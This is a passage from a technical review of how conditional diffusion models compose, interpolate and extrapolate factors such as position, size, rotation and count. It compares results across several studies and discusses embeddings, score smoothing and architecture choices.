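| 4 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 1 | 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 1 | 59.1% |
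| 4 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 × 8 | 75% | 6 | 3 | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 75% | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Four other settings, with 8 or 12 colours per shape, also reached 100%, so accuracy levels off once each shape occurs with about six colours. Coverage predicts accuracy less well, since settings with 25% coverage ranged from 38.4% to 100%. Among the settings with four colours per shape, accuracy was lowest when each colour occurred with only one shape, so the number of shapes per colour seems to matter as well as the number of colours per shape.

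The threshold of six is approximate. Across the 12 settings, the number of colours per shape explained 62% of the variation in accuracy, the total number of combinations explained 60%, and coverage explained 49%. The first two figures are too close to show which factor better predicts accuracy. Some settings had only one training run, and results for the smallest training set varied greatly between runs. The choice of combinations had less effect. With four shapes, eight colours and 50% coverage, four of five random selections gave 100% accuracy and the fifth gave 87.5%.

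Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove that two combinations per value are enough for perfect recognition if the network represents each image as a sum of one part per factor. So few are needed because each combination can link a new value to those already present. The first cross introduces one x and one y, and each further cross can add one new value. With 32 values per coordinate, 63 well-chosen crosses therefore determine all 1,024 by addition and subtraction. Trained networks need more because they do not start out with such a representation. In the experiments with classifiers, it emerged only when the training combinations were highly diverse.

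Factors with only two values can require even fewer combined examples. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained a diffusion transformer on photographs of faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile. Training covered four of the eight combinations. Because some of the others differed from all four in at least two factors, the four must have been a base combination and the three that change one factor of it. Each changed value therefore appeared in only one training combination, yet the model could put the changes together.

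This training set resembles one made up of a blank canvas and single stripes, which was not enough for the diffusion model of Liang and colleagues. The results may differ because every photograph shows a complete face, with a value for all three factors, whereas a stripe image lacks one of its two parts. The face network already has examples of hair colour and a smile together, and only needs to change their values.

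Farid and colleagues also found that the labels matter. On synthetic shapes, their model composed reliably when it was given the exact value of every factor. When they replaced the exact values with two-way labels, or randomly omitted a tenth of the labels during training, the model failed on some unseen combinations. Captions usually leave things out, so a number of examples that is enough with complete labels may be too small with captions.

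### "Few" in each setting

Counting partners puts the main results on a common scale:

| Task | Isolated stripes in training | Partners that were enough | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosses, decoder | yes | none | not directly comparable |
| crosses, diffusion | yes | partly visible ones at the edge | high |
| bumps, decoder | yes | about 7 per coordinate value | 90% |
| bumps, diffusion | yes | about 50 per coordinate value at the default spacing | up to 70% |
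| colour and shape, diffusion | no | about 6 per shape | 100% |
| position with size, shape or angle, diffusion | no | 3 to 4 per position | 99.7% to 100% |

The figure of 50 is high because the default spacing puts ten positions in every pixel, and because 20% was the smallest share of bumps for which Liang and colleagues reported results. The true minimum could be much lower.

The figures for pairs without stripes apply to scattered gaps. Six partners might not be enough if all six were on the same side of a large missing block. For spots, isolated stripes have so far been the most effective way to fill such a block, but the diffusion model still got at least three in ten wrong.

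## Asking for values between the trained ones

Liang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models "interpolate poorly". Sethi and colleagues also asked their models for values between the trained ones, and the models got 96.8% of sizes, 97.4% of positions and 100% of angles right.

The two groups left gaps of very different sizes in their training data. The cross-shaped gap is six pixels wide, and its middle is three times the permitted error from the nearest trained value. Sethi and colleagues asked for midpoints on a fine grid of trained positions, and each midpoint is only 0.4 times the permitted error from the nearest trained position.

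### What midpoints on a fine grid can show

A comparison with the nearest-training rule shows how much of each score requires interpolation:

| Factor | Distance from midpoint to nearest trained value | Error allowed | Nearest-training rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | 0.5 pixels | about 5% of the radius | about 70% | 96.8% |
| position | 0.8 pixels | 2 pixels | 100% | 97.4% |
| rotation | 0.5° | 5° | 100% | 100% |

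The scores for position and rotation are not evidence of interpolation, because a model could reach them by repeating trained values. The average rotation error at the midpoints, 0.54°, can't distinguish interpolation from repetition either, because the scoring program compares each arrow with templates at whole degrees. If the requested angle is 45.5°, the program measures an error of half a degree whether the arrow is at 45°, 45.5° or 46°.

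Size is more informative, because the permitted error is smaller for smaller circles. A circle of radius 15 overlaps one of radius 15.5 by 94%, which is above the 90% threshold, so it counts as correct for a request of 15.5. For a request of 5.5, radii 5 and 6 both fail, with overlaps of 83% and 84%. The nearest trained radii also fail for requests of 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. These four requested radii make up 27% of the fifteen midpoints, and the models failed on only 3.2% of all requests. Even if all the failures were at these four radii, the models drew 88% of those requests correctly. They can therefore draw sizes that were absent from training, at least when the trained sizes are one pixel apart.

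### Angles trained 30° apart

Sethi and colleagues also trained a few models on much coarser grids of angles. With a spacing of 30°, a midpoint is 15° from any trained angle, three times the permitted error. The next table compares each model's average error at the midpoints with that of the nearest-training rule:

| Trained angles | Spacing | Nearest-training rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° to 285° | 30° | 15° | 2.6° |
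| 90° to 240° | 30° | 15° | 3.1° |
| 30° to 300° | 30° | 15° | 10.6° |
| 90° to 255° | 15° | 7.5° | 2.4° |

All four models did better than the rule. Of the three models whose trained angles were 30° apart, two had errors about four fifths smaller than the rule's, while the third's error was less than a third smaller. All three drew their trained angles with average errors below 0.2°, so poor training doesn't explain the difference. The third model also had the most trained angles, ten, compared with nine and six for the other two.

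Each row is a single training run, and very different patterns of error can produce the same average. The weakest model has nine midpoints, so an error of 90° at one of them would add 10° to its average. It may have interpolated well almost everywhere and failed badly once, or it may have drawn most arrows too close to a trained angle. Template matching also assigns an angle to any drawing, including a smeared arrow or two overlapping ones, so a low error doesn't guarantee a clean arrow.

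These models received each angle as its sine and cosine, which probably helped them interpolate. The average of the codes for 30° and 60° is (0.683, 0.683), and the code for 45° is (0.707, 0.707). The input for 45° is therefore already almost exactly halfway between those of its trained neighbours.

### Widening the gap

Liang and colleagues measured how interpolation depends on the width of a gap in the training data by removing a vertical band of x values from the middle of the canvas. They trained models on the remaining crosses and tested them on crosses inside the band. Accuracy fell gradually as the band widened. In UMAP plots of the internal activity, the sheet of positions became more disconnected as the width increased from 1.0 to 3.5 to 8.0 pixels. Their explanation for both results is that crosses at neighbouring positions share dark pixels, so their internal codes also overlap,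 and this link between the two sides weakens as the gap grows.

However, accuracy could also decline gradually without interpolation. Suppose a model always used the nearest trained x. Requests within one pixel of either edge of the gap would still pass. That includes every request if the gap is at most 2 pixels wide, and about $2/W$ of them if its width $W$ is larger. Accuracy would be 100% at a width of 1.0, 57% at 3.5 and 25% at 8.0. Only accuracy above this curve is evidence that the model interpolates.

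The disconnected sheet is also ambiguous, because activity at the last denoising step may mostly reflect the image being drawn. If a model draws every cross at one edge of the gap or the other, the activity will form two groups just because the images do.

### Why a network fills gaps at all

Success on untrained values depends on how the network generalizes. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies this in models that receive no condition. Its analysis uses the score, which gives the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest at each noised point. The score differs from the noise estimate only by a known factor.

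The simplest example has two training points on a line, at −1 and +1. After adding noise with variance $t$, the exact score at $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{\tanh(x/t) - x}{t}$$

When little noise is left, $\tanh(x/t)$ is practically +1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$. Denoising with the exact score therefore moves every point to one of the two training points, with a sharp switch at zero, so a model that learned this function perfectly would only reproduce its training data.

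Trained networks tend to learn a smoother function. Chen approximates it with three straight pieces. Two of them follow the exact score near the training points, and the third joins them across the middle. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance from each training point to the start of the middle piece, which shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ as the noise decreases. A point at $x_t$ then ends at

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} x_t/(1-\delta_t) & \text{if } |x_t| \le 1-\delta_t \\ \operatorname{sign}(x_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

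With $\delta_t = 0.4$, a point at 0.3 ends at 0.5, halfway between the middle and the right-hand training point. The exact score would take it to 1. A point at 0.7 ends at 1 in both cases.

Chen proves that, at low noise, this three-piece function is close to the smoothest one that fits the exact score within a given error. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned functions of nearly the same shape. When the two training points lie in a space with more dimensions, smoothing spreads the samples along the line between them, but the noise in all other directions still disappears. Stopping the denoising early would instead leave noisy copies of the training points.

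*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) demonstrates the effect by smoothing the score directly. With little smoothing, the samples stay close to the training data. As the smoothing width increases from 0.02 to 0.12, the samples begin to fill parts of the underlying surface that had no training points.

In another of Chen's experiments, the training points were evenly spaced around a circle, and the samples formed a polygon with nearly straight edges between neighbouring points. The polygon follows the circle closely if there are many points, and cuts across it if there are few. Images have the same problem, because the image of a spot moving across the canvas follows a curved path through the space of all possible images, and a straight line between two points on that path consists of blends of two spots.

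### When a blend is good enough

The models of Liang and colleagues and of Sethi and colleagues receive a condition, so what matters is how the noise estimate changes from one condition to the next. In the data of Liang and colleagues, each condition has exactly one image. For condition $a$ with image $I_a$, the exact noise estimate follows from the mixing formula:

$$\epsilon_a = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,I_a}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

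Suppose that, for a request between two trained conditions $a$ and $b$, the network's estimate is a weighted average of the estimates for the two:

$$(1-w)\,\epsilon_a + w\,\epsilon_b = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big[(1-w)\,I_a + w\,I_b\big]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This weighted average of $I_a$ and $I_b$ is the exact estimate for a single image, so denoising produces a blend of the two training images.

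*Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (2025) uses a rule of this form in a small example with two trained conditions, 0 and 1. At a condition $z$ between them, a sample's direction of motion is $1-z$ times the direction for condition 0 plus $z$ times the direction for condition 1. When the trained conditions fill a continuous range, the rule averages over nearby conditions, with weights that fall as the inverse cube of the distance at large distances.

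Whether a blend is a correct image depends on how far apart the two training images are. The next table gives the darkness of an equal blend of two vertical stripes, one at each edge of a gap, with σ = 1 and a full stripe counted as 1:

| Width of the gap | Darkness in the middle | Darkness at each edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 pixels | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 3.5 pixels | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 6.0 pixels | 0.11 | 0.50 |
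| 8.0 pixels | 0.02 | 0.50 |

In gaps up to about 2.8 pixels wide, the blend has a single peak in the middle, so it looks like a correct stripe. In a six-pixel gap, it is two separate half-strength stripes. For the request (16, 5), the result would be a horizontal line at y = 5 and two faint vertical lines near x = 13 and x = 19. The scoring program would mark y correct and x wrong, which matches what Liang and colleagues found.

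They attribute this failure to nearly orthogonal codes for neighbouring values, but a network whose noise estimates change smoothly with x could produce the same scores. The accuracy in the gap therefore doesn't show that the network treats positions like categories. The images would be more informative, because a blend contains two faint vertical lines, while a model that picks the nearest trained value produces a single dark line.

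Blending could also explain the success on fine grids. An equal blend of circles with radii 5 and 6 is a disc with a half-strength ring one pixel wide. At this resolution, it is hard to distinguish from a circle of radius 5.5, which also has partly shaded pixels along its edge. The blend has the same total darkness as a circle of radius 5.52. The 96.8% for size is therefore evidence that the models produce new values, but not that they do more than average neighbouring images.

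The arrow results are harder to explain this way, because a blend of two arrows 30° apart is a pair of faint arrows that cross or fan out. The models with average errors of 2.6° and 3.1° had therefore learned to rotate the arrow, unless template matching misidentified such pairs as single arrows at the midpoint. Chen also found that small networks could follow some curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions, so learned smoothing doesn't always interpolate in a straight line across a gap.

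More capacity may reduce the smoothing. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that ordinary networks base the last steps of denoising on several nearby training images, but that larger networks can reproduce more of the exact score's sharp changes. Consistent with this, when Sethi and colleagues replaced their standard network with one about 14 times as large, accuracy on sizes between the trained ones fell to 85.3%. Accuracy on positions did not fall, but the position test is too easy to detect such a loss.

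### Samples between separate clusters

Smoothing can also produce intermediate values when none are requested. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained an unconditional model on numbers from three narrow clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 million samples, some fell between neighbouring clusters, where the true distribution has almost no probability. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap. More training data and more denoising steps also reduced the number of these samples.

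When the training data formed 25 clusters in a square grid, the in-between samples appeared only between nearest neighbours, not along the diagonals. The learned score was smooth where the exact score changes abruptly between clusters. When Aithal and colleagues generated samples with the exact score, the in-between samples disappeared.

*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty on the network's weights made the learned score smoother, and more samples fell between the clusters.

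These experiments support the smoothing explanation, but they measure something different from the interpolation tests. In the cluster data, an in-between value such as 1.5 is an error, and the model produces one only occasionally. In an interpolation test, the condition specifies the in-between value, and a good model should produce it every time. A high rate of in-between samples on the cluster data therefore doesn't predict high accuracy on an interpolation test.

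Aithal and colleagues also describe a case in which the network seems to interpolate internally instead of blending pixels. Their training images contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice. In a two-dimensional plot of the bottleneck's activity, images with two squares lay between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom, yet the second square was complete. If a network can combine internal codes in this way and still draw sharp shapes, it might also average the codes of two angles and draw one arrow at an angle between them. The plot is weak evidence of internal interpolation, because such plots can distort distances.

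### A gap in the trained speeds

The width of a gap also matters for video. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue et al., 2024) trained diffusion models on videos of a ball moving at constant speed. The model receives the first three frames, which determine the speed, and generates the rest. In one experiment, the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, with none in between.

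When the first frames showed a ball moving at a speed between the trained ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model continued the motion correctly at most of the missing speeds. Putting some of the missing speeds back into the training data also helped, and since the total stayed at 200,000 videos, the improvement came from the variety of speeds rather than the amount of data.

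The widest gap covered 2.5 of the 3.0 units between the lowest and highest speeds, or 83% of the range, so this is a much harder test than a six-pixel gap on a 32-pixel canvas. It is easier in another respect, because the first frames already show the ball at the right speed and the model only has to continue the motion. Even so, the ball's speed shifted from its starting value toward the trained speeds. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the model imitates the closest training examples instead of applying a general rule.

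They also trained models on collisions between two balls and left out square regions of the possible pairs of initial speeds. In squares with training data on all sides, the errors were about as small as on trained pairs. Each speed in a missing pair still occurred in training with other speeds of the other ball, so this test is closer to composition than to interpolation. It has the same ambiguity as the central square gap in the spot experiments.

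### One model could give both results

The claims of Liang and colleagues and of Sethi and colleagues could both be true of the same model. On the default grid of Liang and colleagues, neighbouring positions are 0.1 pixels apart, so a midpoint is only 0.05 pixels from a trained value. If they had tested midpoints, a model that drew the nearest trained cross would have passed. Sethi and colleagues did not remove a wide band from any of their fine grids. It is fair to say that models "interpolate poorly" across a six-pixel gap and near-perfectly across steps of about one pixel or one degree, but neither result supports a general statement about interpolation that omits the width of the gap.

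The arrow and cross results still disagree when the arrows are trained 30° apart, but by less. For the arrow model trained from 90° to 240°, each gap covers 20% of the trained range, and the cross model's six-pixel gap covers 19% of the canvas. In both cases, the distance from the middle of the gap to the nearest trained value is three times the permitted error. Yet the arrow model was off by only 3.1° on average, while the cross model usually got the missing coordinate wrong.

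Several differences could explain this. The two groups used different networks and embeddings. Arrows at neighbouring angles share some dark pixels near the middle, whereas stripes six pixels apart barely overlap. The arrow model also had to fit only six widely spaced angles, while the stripe model had to fit hundreds of closely spaced positions on either side of one gap. Fitting a few widely spaced values may constrain a network less, so that its output can vary smoothly between them.

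The models that Sethi and colleagues trained on pairs of factors could help narrow this down. Their trained positions are 7 pixels apart, so a midpoint between two neighbours is 3.5 pixels from either, beyond the permitted 2 pixels. Requesting those midpoints would show whether the transformer can interpolate across wide gaps in position as well as in angle. The test would also have to score the circle's size, because a blend of two circles has its centroid exactly halfway between them and would pass on position alone.

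## Asking for values beyond the trained range

A value inside a gap has trained neighbours on both sides, so a network can approximate it by averaging them. Past the end of the trained range, all the neighbours are on one side. A network can then repeat the last trained value, continue the trend, or produce an image that does neither. In Sethi and colleagues' single-factor experiments, models usually continued the trend for a short distance and then failed.

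### Results for the four factors

Every model in this table drew its trained values correctly in 100% of samples. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs that used the same images but different random seeds, and therefore different initial weights.

| Factor | Trained values | Tested values | Nearest-training rule | Model | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | radii 5 to 20 | radii 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 | 7.1% | 51.5% ± 7.5 | 3 |
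| position | up to 18 pixels from the middle in x and y | 320 positions, 4.6 or 5.8 pixels outside that square | 0% | 29.7% ± 16.8 | 3 |
| rotation | 45° to 315° | all other whole degrees | 11.2% | 68.0% ± 28.9 | 10 |
| count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | 0% | 52.5% ± 34.5 | 3 |

A run succeeded at a given circle size if at least half of its samples passed. All three runs succeeded at radii 3 and 4 and from 21 to 24, two succeeded at 25, one at 26 and none from 27 on. The oversized circles began to look square. One run succeeded at radius 2, and at radius 1 the models drew nothing.

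The edge of the canvas doesn't explain the upper limit. Sethi and colleagues also trained single models on other ranges, and the limits moved with the training data:

| Trained radii | Radii drawn correctly |
|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 5 to 18 |
| 5 to 20 | 3 to 24 |
| 11 to 26 | 7 to at least 32 |

A circle of radius 32 fills the width of the canvas, so a network of this kind can draw circles with radii far above 24 if its training range ends closer to them. The distance it can extrapolate above that range also grew, from 2 pixels to at least 6, partly because the scoring is more lenient with large circles.

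For position, accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the trained square to 11% at 5.8 pixels. When asked for distant positions, the models usually drew the circle closer in than requested, just outside the trained area, sometimes with a small extra fragment beside it. Other images contained several circles. In 256 of the 320 requests, only one of the two coordinates was outside its trained range. The published score combines x and y, so it doesn't show whether the coordinate within its trained range stayed correct.

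Count gave the least consistent results. One run correctly left the canvas empty when asked for no circles, but failed on 1, 8 and 9. Another usually drew 1, 8 and 9 circles correctly, but drew one to three when asked for none. Even with an easy layout of small circles on well-separated sites, these models needed 3,000 epochs to learn the trained counts, three times as many as for the other factors. When Sethi and colleagues used larger circles in random positions and the usual 1,000 epochs, the models drew about 55% of the trained counts correctly and about 15% of the untrained ones.

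### Ten runs on rotation

The average for rotation is the highest of the four, but it describes none of the ten runs. Their scores on untrained angles fall into separate groups:

| Runs | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| four | 0.5° to 1.9° | 99.9% to 100% |
| three | 8° to 15° | 32% to 63% |
| three | 43° to 59° | 37% to 53% |

The three worst runs failed mainly within about 15° of 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. There they drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. Template matching assigned an angle even to these blobs, often 210°, so the average errors of 43° to 59° include angles assigned to blobs as well as to arrows. When asked for 10°, one of the three middling runs drew recognizable arrows, but at 22° to 24°.

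Inside the training range, the ten runs were practically identical, with average errors between 0.24° and 0.37°. The training images therefore did not determine how a network would behave outside the range, where the runs differed because of their random starting weights.

Researchers have seen similar splits in transformers that learn to add numbers. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports five runs per setting on the same data. Accuracy was stable for numbers of the trained length but varied widely for longer ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes such results as a mixture of successful and failing runs, whose mean can be far from the most common outcome. For rotation, the share of successful runs is therefore a better summary than the mean. Four of the ten runs succeeded everywhere and three collapsed. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the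 collapse rate is 11% to 60%.

### Why angles are a special case

The rotation models receive each angle as its sine and cosine, so 0° and 360° have the same input. The untrained angles, from 315° through 0° to 45°, therefore form a 90° gap with trained angles on both sides. For a network with this input, the rotation test largely tests interpolation.

A request for 0° also requires some extrapolation. The codes for 45° and 315° are (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Their average is (0, 0.707), whereas the code for 0° is (0, 1). The largest cosine in training is 0.707, so the network has to exceed it by 17% of the range of trained cosines.

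The spacing of the trained angles matters as well as the width of the gap:

| Trained angles | Spacing | Width of the untrained gap | Accuracy in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° to 329° | 1° | 61° | 100% |
| 45° to 315° | 1° | 90° | 68.0% (ten runs) |
| 30° to 300° | 30° | 90° | 11.2% |
| 45° to 285° | 30° | 120° | 14.7% |
| 90° to 269° | 1° | 181° | 45.9% |

The two models with a 90° gap are the most useful comparison. The one with coarse spacing scored 11.2%, the same as the nearest-training rule, and its average error of 26.4° was slightly worse than the rule's 22.8°. Yet models trained on angles 30° apart could fill the gaps between them fairly well in two of three cases. Filling narrow gaps evidently requires a different ability from continuing past the last trained value. One possible reason is that closely spaced angles near the end of the range show how the image changes with each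 degree, and a network needs that information to continue the change. Apart from the main configuration, each row is a single run, so the exact percentages mean little.

### Comparing the factors at the same distance

The headline percentages don't rank the factors fairly, because the tests extend to different distances. Radius 30 lies outside the trained range by two thirds of the range's width, but no tested angle or position lies outside by more than a sixth. Sethi and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the width of the trained range:

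| Distance outside, as a share of the range | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.07 | 100% | – | 95.6% | – |
| 0.07 to 0.14 | 100% | 48.8% | 51.5% | – |
| 0.14 to 0.17 | – | 11.5% | 43.7% | – |
| 0.17 to 0.25 | 72.5% | – | – | 55.0% |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 44.2% | – | – | 50.0% |
| 0.45 to 0.67 | 0% | – | – | – |

When distance outside the trained range is measured in widths of that range, size is easier than position and rotation at equal distances, although its overall score is lower than rotation's. Size and count are too close to rank, because each leads at one of the two distances they share and the runs vary widely. Distance can also be measured in multiples of the permitted error. Radius 24 is about 3.3 permitted errors outside the range, and all three size runs reach it. The nearer ring of positions is 2.3 permitted errors outside, and the models get about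 half of those requests right. The angle 0° is nine permitted errors outside, and four of ten runs draw it correctly, so the best rotation runs reach farthest in this unit. Size beats position in both units, but rotation's rank depends on the unit.

How far a model extrapolates is better measured relative to the size of the image than in raw pixels. When Sethi and colleagues doubled the width of the canvas and scaled the circles and tolerances to match, size accuracy outside the trained range was 46.8%, close to the original 51.5%. The position models extrapolated farther in pixels, but about as far relative to the image.

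### More images, larger networks and stronger guidance

A natural response to these failures is to train on more data. Sethi and colleagues increased the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 while keeping the number of training steps about the same. In this experiment the tests stop closer to the trained range (radius 25 instead of 30, for example), so the scores for size and position are higher than in the main results:

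| Factor | 10,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| size | 77.6% | 80.4% |
| position | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| rotation | 81.2% | 64.2% |
| count | 14.6% | 13.3% |

All of these changes are within the variation between runs. The added images only repeated the trained values, so they contained little new information about what a larger circle looks like.

A network with 306 million parameters, about fourteen times as many as the standard one, did not remove the limit either. Average accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.5% for position and from 52.5% to 72.1% for count, but varied widely between runs. Average accuracy fell from 51.5% to 44.5% for size and from 68.0% to 62.0% for rotation, and one of the three rotation runs again collapsed near 0°.

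Classifier-free guidance is a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its condition more closely. During training, the program hides the condition in some of the examples, here one in ten, so the network learns to estimate the noise both with the condition $c$ and without it. During generation, the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates by a factor $s$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

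A guidance factor of $s = 1$ means no guidance. Larger factors exaggerate the effect of a requested value such as "radius 27", which could produce a larger circle. Sethi and colleagues tested this on one size model trained for guidance. Factors up to 4 raised its upper limit from radius 22 to 24, which the standard models reach without guidance. Its accuracy outside the trained range was below the standard models' 51.5% at every factor, and below 10% at factors of 10 or more.

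Kang and colleagues also found that more data and larger networks did not reliably reduce errors outside the trained range, in their case for videos of moving balls. They trained networks of 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos, then tested them on speeds and ball sizes outside the trained ranges. For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest of these networks, trained on the most data, had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the range and 0.427 outside it. The error inside the range is close to the minimum the measurement allows, since the true videos give 0.010. For a mid-sized network, the error outside the range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the data grew tenfold each time, so it did not improve steadily.

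They also trained models on speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and showed them slower balls. A model that had seen only balls moving right made the slow balls move too fast. When the training data also included mirrored videos, in which balls move left, the slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway through. If leftward speeds count as negative, the mirrored data covers speeds from −4.0 to −2.5, so a speed of 1.0 now lies in a gap between two trained ranges. As with angles, whether a requested value is inside or outside the trained range depends on how one writes the values down.

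A network that generates physically implausible videos may still contain information about what is plausible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) ran the generation process backwards from finished videos and examined the network's internal states. These states could be used to tell whether a video was physically plausible, even in networks whose own videos broke the same physical laws. But recognizing plausible motion is easier than producing it, so this result doesn't show that the networks had learned the laws in a form they could use for generation.

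### How the condition encodes the value

The choice that made the largest difference in the experiments of Sethi and colleagues was the embedding. Their standard models use a linear embedding, which multiplies the value by a list of learned weights and adds a constant to each result. A small learned network then processes the list. They compared this with two encodings that many transformers use for the positions of words, sinusoidal and rotary, and with a sentence processed by CLIP's text encoder:

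| Encoding | Size outside the range | Rotation outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| linear (sine and cosine for rotation) | 51.5% | 68.0% |
| sinusoidal | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| rotary | 9.9% | 38.1% |
| sentence, CLIP encoder | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| nearest-training rule | 7.1% | 11.2% |

The sinusoidal code for a radius $r$ consists of 128 pairs $(\cos \omega r, \sin \omega r)$, with frequencies $\omega$ from 1 down to about 1/10,000. The next table compares the fastest pair, a slower one and one entry of a linear code with a weight of 0.1:

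| Radius | Linear entry | Fastest pair, ω = 1 | Sine at ω = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2.0 | (0.41, 0.91) | 0.20 |
| 25 | 2.5 | (0.99, −0.13) | 0.25 |

In the linear code, increasing the radius from 20 to 25 continues the same straight line. In the fastest sinusoidal pair, radius 25 is almost the same as radius 6, because the pair returns to its starting point every 6.3 pixels. The slower pairs continue their trend, so the full code for 25 combines fast pairs that resemble those of much smaller circles with slow pairs that correspond to a larger circle than any in training. The network has no examples from which to learn which to follow.

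For size, the sinusoidal models score the same as the nearest-training rule, which draws a circle of radius 20 for every larger request. The rule passes at one of the fourteen tested radii, because a circle of radius 20 overlaps one of radius 21 by 91%. The matching score alone doesn't show that the sinusoidal models also drew radius 20 for every larger request.

For rotation, the three codes differ in how fully they wrap around. The sinusoidal version receives the angle as a fraction of a full turn, from 0 to 1, so even its fastest pair changes steadily and never returns to its start. The code is smooth and ordered, but 0° and 359° are at opposite ends. The rotary version receives the angle in radians, so its fastest component completes a full circle but the slower ones do not. The standard code wraps completely. Accuracy is 26.6% with the sinusoidal code, 38.1% with the rotary code and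 68.0% with the standard code. A code seems to help when it changes in the same way as the factor, along a line for size and around a circle for angles. Sethi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

The models for pairs of factors support this. They encoded angles without wrapping and were trained on only four angles, 90° apart. Given angles between 330° and 30°, they drew nearly every arrow at the nearest trained angle and scored 0%, though the coarse spacing probably contributed to the failure.

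Specifying the size in a sentence works worst. With CLIP, accuracy had already dropped to 13.3% on sizes between the trained ones, so failure beyond them is unsurprising. Liao, Weng and colleagues (2025) show part of the reason in *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution*. They encoded prompts naming different blur strengths and compared each with the prompt for a strength of 1.0. The prompt for 0.1 was closer to it than the prompt for 0.9 was, and overall the order of the similarities barely correlated with the order of the numbers (−0.13). A learned layer after the encoder can match each trained sentence to the right size, but that doesn't determine which size a new sentence will map to.

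A model can encode values in the right order and still fail to draw them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, could read large numbers off Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's encoded prompts in the right order, but the number of objects in the picture stopped following the request soon after ten. When they put a noisy picture of the right number of objects, arranged in a grid, into the starting noise, the model drew the requested count in 59% of images, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The model can therefore draw that many objects, but the number word doesn't reliably make it do so.

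Encoding also had a strong effect in Bradley's experiments, where each training image contained one to three objects. Two models differed only in how they received the objects' locations. One received a grid laid over the image, with a mark in each occupied cell, and could draw up to seven objects in at least some samples. The other received a list of coordinates with ten slots and never drew more than three. In the grid model, the noise estimate at each point depended mainly on nearby marks, so adding a fourth mark elsewhere barely affected the objects already requested. In the list model, the estimate also depended on distant locations. Bradley's task is easier than the count task in the experiments of Sethi and colleagues, because the condition specifies where every object goes.

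### Architecture and image format

Sethi and colleagues also varied other design choices, one at a time. A latent model works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate pretrained network produces and later expands. Adaptive normalization uses the condition to rescale the activity in every layer, instead of adding the condition to the input as extra vectors.

| Model | Size | Rotation | Count |
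|---|---|---|---|
| standard transformer on pixels | 51.5% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| transformer on compressed images | 7.1% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| U-Net on pixels, same number of parameters | 21.2% | 11.2% | 79.6% |
| transformer with adaptive normalization | 31.0% | 58.5% | 72.5% |

No design is best for every factor. The U-Net has the highest average for count but does no better than the nearest-training rule for rotation. Adaptive normalization raises the accuracy for position from 29.7% to 61.5% but lowers it for size.

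The poor result with compressed images may be because the transformer divides them into only 16 patches, compared with 1,024 for the pixel version. With 64 patches, a latent model reached 36.1% for size but only 18.5% for rotation. On the larger canvas, a latent model with 64 patches roughly matched the pixel models for size and position, but not for rotation.

Liang and colleagues used a U-Net and sinusoidal codes, both of which lowered accuracy for size and rotation here. Their models might therefore extrapolate worse than Sethi and colleagues' standard models, but neither group tested a U-Net with sinusoidal codes on values outside the trained range.

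Some of the differences for rotation in the table could be due to chance, because most variants have only three runs. The average of three of the ten standard runs ranges from 36.8% to 100%, depending on which three are chosen. The averages for adaptive normalization (58.5%) and the larger network (62.0%) are well within this range, so they are not evidence of a real difference. The averages for the U-Net, the latent model and the sinusoidal code are all below it, which makes a real disadvantage more likely.

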